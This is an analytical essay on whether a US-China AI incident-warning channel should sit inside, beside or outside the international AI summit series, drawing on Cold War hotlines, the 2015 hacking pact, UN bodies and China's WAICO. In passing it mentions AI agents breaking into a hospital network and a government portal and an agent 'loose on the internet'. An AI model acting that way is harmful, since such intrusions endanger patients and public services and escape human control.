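Other countries could at least find out for themselves, because radioactive particles drift across borders and any country with a filter and a laboratory can measure them. An AI agent that breaks into a hospital's network leaves traces only in particular computers, and investigators may not be able to follow them back to a developer. Governments also license nuclear plants and know where they are, while a published AI model can run almost anywhere. An AI version of the convention would therefore need stronger duties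 on companies. It would also need an organisation to receive the warnings, which the summit series does not have.

### Three patterns and their limits

| Case | Who negotiated it | Relation to a wider forum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | American and Soviet delegates to the disarmament committee | Beside the forum | Use in two Middle East wars |
| Risk reduction centers, 1987 | American and Soviet officials | Multilateral agreements later used the offices | Reliable messages; effect on risk unproven |
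| Climate targets, 2014 | The American and Chinese governments | Beside the UN talks, which later adopted some wording | A broad agreement that the United States later left |
| Commercial hacking, 2015 | The American and Chinese governments | The G20 later adopted the promise | A decline in break-ins with disputed causes, then accusations of a breach |
| US-China lines, 2001 and 2023 | The American and Chinese governments | None evident | No prompt contact |
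| Nuclear accident convention, 1986 | Governments working through the IAEA | Multilateral from the start | Wide membership, but silence in 2017 |

Some cases fit more than one pattern. The climate announcement came out alongside a forum and also contributed to the forum's text. The hotline idea moved the other way, from a multilateral draft into a two-country agreement. A wider forum can therefore give a two-country channel a proposal, a place to negotiate or a larger audience without running the channel.

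Larger groups also differed in whether they adopted wording or working arrangements from two-country channels. The G20 adopted wording within weeks, while the risk reduction centers took on multilateral work over several years. Setting up an office, agreeing on message formats and training staff take longer than editing a text.

These examples establish that each pattern is possible. The hotline shows that rivals can use a multilateral meeting to arrange a private line, and the silence of 2017 shows that a treaty does not guarantee a warning. But these are well-known cases picked for comparison, so they cannot show how likely each pattern is. A two-country channel that never influenced a wider forum is less likely to appear in histories of that forum, and some channels may have closed without anyone outside government knowing about them.

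Estimating the odds would require a full list of such channels and a count of how many later connected with a multilateral body. Even then, the count would mix cases that differ in technology, leaders and the state of relations. The two-country cases compared here are also not fully independent, because the United States took part in all of them, and Obama and Xi reached both the climate and hacking agreements within a year of each other.

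## Whether the channel belongs inside, outside or alongside the summits

The US-China talks of 2024 and the AI dialogue of 2026 are both outside the summit series by the four tests of mandate, membership, ministries and information flow. Neither government has published anything that links them to the summits.

| Test | Geneva talks, May 2024 | AI dialogue, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave the mandate? | Presidents Biden and Xi | Presidents Trump and Xi |
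| Who takes part? | The two governments | The two governments |
| Which ministries run it? | Foreign-policy and technical officials; some overlap with the summits | Finance and trade officials; no known overlap |
| What information reaches the summits? | None on record | None on record |
| Result | Outside | Outside |

The clearest test of whether the channel belongs inside the summits is who mandated it. According to Sputnik, Bessent said the United States had established the new dialogue at Trump's direction. Biden and Xi agreed to the earlier talks in the same month as the Bletchley Park summit. The summit may have helped put AI on their agenda, but the summit texts contain no request for them to meet.

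The ministries involved in the US-China channel overlapped more with those at the summits in 2024 than they do now. China's science ministry sent its vice-minister to Bletchley Park and also took part in the Geneva talks. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent and He Lifeng met for about eight hours in New York and discussed, among other things, a way to notify each other of AI incidents, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*. The Treasury had not led the American side at Bletchley Park, Seoul or Paris.

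The US-China dialogue is scheduled around economic summits rather than AI summits. VOA reported that officials would probably hold the next round around the APEC summit in Shenzhen, and the two presidents will next meet at the G20.

The incident channel has the same mandate and members as the dialogue, so it is also outside the summit series. Whether it should stay there depends partly on what each government thinks of global rules for AI.

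### The American position

Trump told the APEC summit on 19 November, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). The next day he promised "joint guardrails" with Xi.

The two statements are consistent about who should make the rules, since guardrails agreed by two presidents would not come from an international body. In September Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any centralised international control of AI, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*.

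But despite its distrust of global rules, the Trump administration does cooperate with other countries when it can choose them. On 15 November it signed a declaration in San Francisco with nine partners on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The partners include Britain, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates, four of the six past and future hosts of the AI summits.

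The statements are harder to reconcile on whether there should be any rules. Taken literally, "anything to control" AI would include guardrails agreed with Xi. The tension also predates the Shenzhen trip. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is". Yet that week Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments were already discussing safeguards while Trump rejected them in public.

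The contradiction might disappear once the guardrails are defined. If they cover only what governments do, such as sending warnings or keeping people in charge of weapons, American companies would lose no freedom and Trump could stand by his APEC speech. If they limit which models a company may train or release, he would be agreeing with Xi to the kind of control he says he opposes.

Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly with China while keeping its technological lead, according to Global Times (2026). That fits Trump's remarks of 20 November, when he called the United States and China the only leading players and said, "Whoever wins SI wins." A president who sees a race between two countries has much more reason to talk to his rival than to invite eighty other countries.

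### The Chinese position and the UN

Beijing wants the UN at the centre of AI governance and says its talks with Washington are compatible with that. On the Monday after the September summit, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue an "important pathway" to AI that benefits everyone. In the same answer he said the UN should have a central role in building a fairer system, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

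The UN has two new bodies for this work. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all UN members, first met in July 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence. The panel has already said that the Hugging Face break-in exposed the "unravelling" of existing safeguards, according to The Tribune.

Both bodies overlap with the summits. The Global Dialogue gives governments another place to discuss AI, and its membership is much wider than that of the Bletchley Park summit. The panel's work resembles that of the International AI Safety Report, which the summits commissioned. Governments with few AI specialists may not be able to follow both sets of meetings and reports closely. But neither UN body is a warning line. A columnist in The Indian Express groups the panel with the summit declarations as sources of "vocabulary without obligation".

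China has also founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It first proposed WAICO in July 2025, according to Gokce's *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (2026). Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai, and its founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The United States is not among the founders that Xinhua names.

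Xi presented WAICO as China's answer to the Global South, mainly the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The day after the signing, he offered these countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). He also called for AI to remain under human control, and objected to governments that stretch the meaning of national security or put their own security above everyone else's. This was an implicit criticism of the United States, which cites national security for its limits on chip sales.

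WAICO could compete with the summits in a way that the UN bodies cannot. Unlike the summits, it has a founding agreement and a headquarters, and will presumably have permanent staff. If it produced its own definition of an AI incident, its members might adopt that definition and ignore whatever the ministers in Geneva agreed. This is only a possibility for now, since the agreement commits members to broad aims such as AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair".

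It is a little awkward for Beijing to argue for the UN while founding a separate organisation, WAICO. China answers that WAICO will uphold the purposes of the UN Charter. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative on AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). But Guterres also told the Shanghai conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table". WAICO, with 29 founders, does not yet meet that standard, and the US-China dialogue is even further from it.

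### Would the UN be a better home?

The main objection to a UN-centred system is that the United States, which has the most advanced AI companies, rejects it. A UN body could write rules without US cooperation, but it could not test unreleased American models or demand records from their developers.

The UN is also slow, and the Indian Express columnist gives its work on cybersecurity as an example. A group of government experts first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce 11 voluntary norms, including one that states should not attack critical infrastructure. The next round ended in deadlock over self-defence and humanitarian law. In 2018 the General Assembly created two rival tracks, one backed by Russia and the other by the United States. Both reaffirmed the same 11 norms in 2021, and the permanent body that followed still cannot bind anyone. AI agents took much less time to go from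 laboratory tests to breaking into a government portal.

Supporters of the UN can reply that rivals did eventually agree on the norms, because they all took part in the talks. A two-country channel could also handle emergencies while the UN worked slowly on rules. Beijing's approach is therefore more coherent than it first looks, as long as the dialogue with Washington is temporary or specialised.

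It is less clear that China wants the UN to have much power. In September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the EU published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. The Tribune reports that they asked the UN to consider a body that could set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI systems reach dangerous capabilities. They had the International Atomic Energy Agency in mind. China did not sign. The leaders also wanted mandatory testing and outside review, and China had not joined the summits' texts on those subjects either. China may support the UN as a place to negotiate without wanting UN inspectors in Chinese laboratories.

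### What other governments have asked for

The September call is the best evidence of what middle powers want from AI governance. Its signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Kenya, Singapore, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. Kazakhstan is also a founder of WAICO, and the Emirates joined the American declaration in San Francisco, so some of these governments are keeping several options open.

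The leaders published the call a few days before Trump and Xi announced their agreement, so it was not a response to the dialogue. But their proposal that governments report serious AI incidents to one another is directly relevant to the incident channel, and they did not limit the proposal to two countries.

Most criticism of the dialogue as a private arrangement comes from commentators. The Tribune's columnist writes that Washington and Beijing have "built a private room for themselves". Gideon Rachman, in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026), argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent on the two powers and that AI will make this worse. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that although no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, together they can keep some real choice over the technology they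 use.

That may be easier to do with suppliers than with diplomats. The Tribune's columnist points out that American and Chinese companies compete for the same customers, which limits how far their governments can collude and gives countries such as India some leverage. A large buyer could, for example, make a promise of prompt warnings a condition of its contracts with both countries' companies, without needing a place in the US-China channel.

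The Swiss hosts have said a good deal about their own summit but apparently little about the US-China dialogue. On 5 October, ten days after the White House announced the agreement, President Guy Parmelin said in New Delhi that Switzerland was still refining the summit's themes and "exploring how cooperation with key partners could be structured". The Tribune's *President Guy Parmelin hails India's leadership at AI Impact Summit 2026* reports no comment from him on the dialogue. He was there to talk about relations with India, so the omission is weak evidence of his government's views. A host that wants both powers to attend also has good reason not to comment on their private talks.

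Swiss plans give some idea of how the summit might fit with the dialogue. Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, wants to invite mainly ministers responsible for AI instead of heads of government, because he thinks this will make discussions more concrete. He favours regulation but wants it kept to a minimum, according to cash.ch's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz*. He also hopes for a joint declaration that governments would develop further a year later, according to Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen*.

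Members of every parliamentary group in the Swiss National Council, the lower house, have asked the government to put extreme risks at the centre of the summit. They want verifiable results instead of non-binding declarations of intent, according to Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA*. The summit's official priorities, prosperity and trustworthy use, could cover extreme risks but do not emphasise them.

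### Keeping the channel separate

Washington and Beijing have so far kept the dialogue and the incident channel bilateral. Neither government has published a full defence of this choice, but the arguments for it are secrecy, speed and authority.

Officials might show a company's records to one rival government under agreed limits, but each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. A two-country line is also faster, because neither side has to consult a larger group before sending a message. And the presidents can order their own agencies to cooperate, which no summit host can do. Triolo told VOA that an incident channel could remain useful even when relations were tense.

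The two presidents' authority supports the channel less than it might seem to, because either president can also use it to order his staff not to answer. Chinese officials have left American calls unanswered before, even though a direct line existed.

Critics object that the arrangement leaves out countries that an AI incident could harm. The Jakarta Post's *A Trump-Xi AI hotline is not governance. ASEAN must build its own* (2026) makes this argument about Southeast Asia, where governments and companies are preparing to use American and Chinese models in finance, logistics and critical infrastructure. The region is not included in the talks, and many of its governments have little capacity of their own to evaluate these models.

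Defenders of a separate channel can reply that these countries need warnings more than they need to take part, and that Washington and Beijing could pass warnings on while keeping the channel private. The Jakarta Post's commentary partly supports this, since it proposes that the ASEAN countries build their own safeguards. It describes the US-China channel as a prudent first step in crisis communication, and its main objection is to mistaking the channel for governance.

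This reply works better for the incident channel than for the dialogue. Speed hardly matters in a scheduled meeting about how to test models, and most testing methods can be published without revealing a company's secrets. If American and Chinese officials agreed privately on what counts as a safe model, their companies might sell models worldwide on that basis, and the customers would have had no say. The two governments could reasonably keep the incident channel private while opening part of the dialogue to others.

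### Bringing it into the summit series

Neither government has proposed putting the dialogue or the channel under the summits. The closest proposal, from the 2025 policy memo, is for a core group on advanced AI.

Linking the channel to the summits could give it more legitimacy, because a country is more likely to trust a warning system it helped design, especially if its hospitals and banks run on foreign models. The summits could also offer scientific help through the International AI Safety Report and the institute network's experience of joint testing.

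The summit series is badly equipped to run the US-China channel. It has no secretariat, so nobody could answer a message at night or keep a sensitive file from one year to the next. Responsibility for the channel would pass from Bern to Abu Dhabi within a year. The Swiss have also decided to invite AI ministers, but Bessent and He Lifeng, who lead the dialogue, are not AI ministers.

Supporters could reply that the two governments, rather than the summits, could run the channel and report to the summit once a year, perhaps giving the number of warnings sent and the average delay. The core group could keep the records. That would be enough to bring the channel inside the series under the mandate test, since it would answer to the summits.

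That would solve the practical problem but not the political one. The US administration opposes "globalist regulation" and would not back even the second International AI Safety Report, so it is unlikely to let dozens of governments review its dealings with China. Rösti's light approach to regulation is much closer to Washington's, so American officials might well attend the Geneva summit and sign another voluntary declaration, but reporting to the summit on a security channel is a far bigger step.

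### Sharing definitions in Geneva

A link would require less of both governments. They would agree on the arrangements between themselves, then share the parts that were not sensitive, such as a definition of a serious AI incident or a standard form for reporting one.

American and Chinese officials could settle the definition and the form in their dialogue by the spring of 2027, then publish both without any information about actual incidents. In June the ministers in Geneva could use their declaration to recommend both to other countries for voluntary use. Rösti's plan to develop the declaration further would allow a revision at the 2028 summit in the Emirates, whose government has already called for incident reporting between countries.

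No government has publicly proposed this sequence, but several analysts recommend parts of it. The Indian Express columnist wants several layers of governance instead of a single treaty, including national laws, thresholds agreed between countries that trigger testing before release, and mandatory reporting of incidents across borders. Global Times' *What can China-US cooperation contribute* argues that US-China dialogue and regional cooperation can complement each other, and that regional groups could build better systems for reporting incidents. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, so its support suggests Beijing would not object to the idea. The article also warns regional groups against rules so strict that they become market barriers, which would also hurt Chinese companies selling AI abroad.

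*US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) draws a useful comparison in its title. A missile warning concerns the country that launched the missile and the country in its path, whereas a disease can spread anywhere, so health officials want every country to recognise the same symptoms and report them in the same way. A copied AI model or an agent loose on the internet is more like a disease in this respect. But officials also need to know quickly whether an intrusion was deliberate, and the missile comparison fits that need better. A private line with a shared reporting form would serve both purposes.

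The main objection is that other countries would copy a definition they had no part in writing. The United States and China might set a high threshold to spare their companies embarrassment. A minor break-in like the one in Australia would then not count as an incident anywhere. The Tribune's columnist, who compares the arrangement to a "duopoly's switchboard", would probably see such a link as a way to make the duopoly look respectable.

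Ministers in Geneva could change the text, though. G20 leaders reworded the US-China promise on commercial hacking before adopting it in 2015, and the ministers could add a lower threshold for incidents that cross any border. Other countries currently have no published US-China definition to discuss, so even a poor one would give them something to amend.

Timing is a more practical difficulty, because the Geneva summit is about six months away and neither government has confirmed a working session of the dialogue since September. The ministries would also need someone to carry the text between the dialogue and the summit, because the Treasury officials who know the dialogue may not attend a meeting of AI ministers.

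American opposition to global rules is less of an obstacle to a voluntary reporting form than to a UN body. The Trump administration endorsed voluntary tools and principles in New Delhi, and the form would require little more of it. China could accept the form for the same reasons it accepted the earlier broad declarations.

### How much room rivalry leaves

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that the United States and China can agree on. According to VOA, he said the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Each side therefore has a reason to avoid any arrangement that might slow it down or help the other.

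McGuire still thinks the talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic goal is for each country to explain how it sees the dangers and what it can do about them at home.

Relations have become harder in one respect since September. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research said in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had probably narrowed the chance of talks on AI safety. She said Chinese officials can see that Washington is divided and "don't really know who they can talk to". That is a particular problem for a dialogue that depends on Bessent, who has publicly complained about the Commerce Department's delays in restricting chip exports. Guo also thinks Trump is less able to deliver what he promises because the Democrats won both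 chambers of Congress in November.

The best evidence so far against McGuire's view is what Trump and Bessent said after Shenzhen about joint guardrails and military decisions, since neither was part of the September agreement. But two spoken claims by one side are not enough to show he was wrong.

McGuire's argument applies more strongly to comparing tests of unreleased models than to sending a short incident notice, which reveals less and protects the sender from a mistaken accusation. Rivalry may therefore prevent the dialogue from producing shared testing standards for the Geneva summit but still allow a common incident form.
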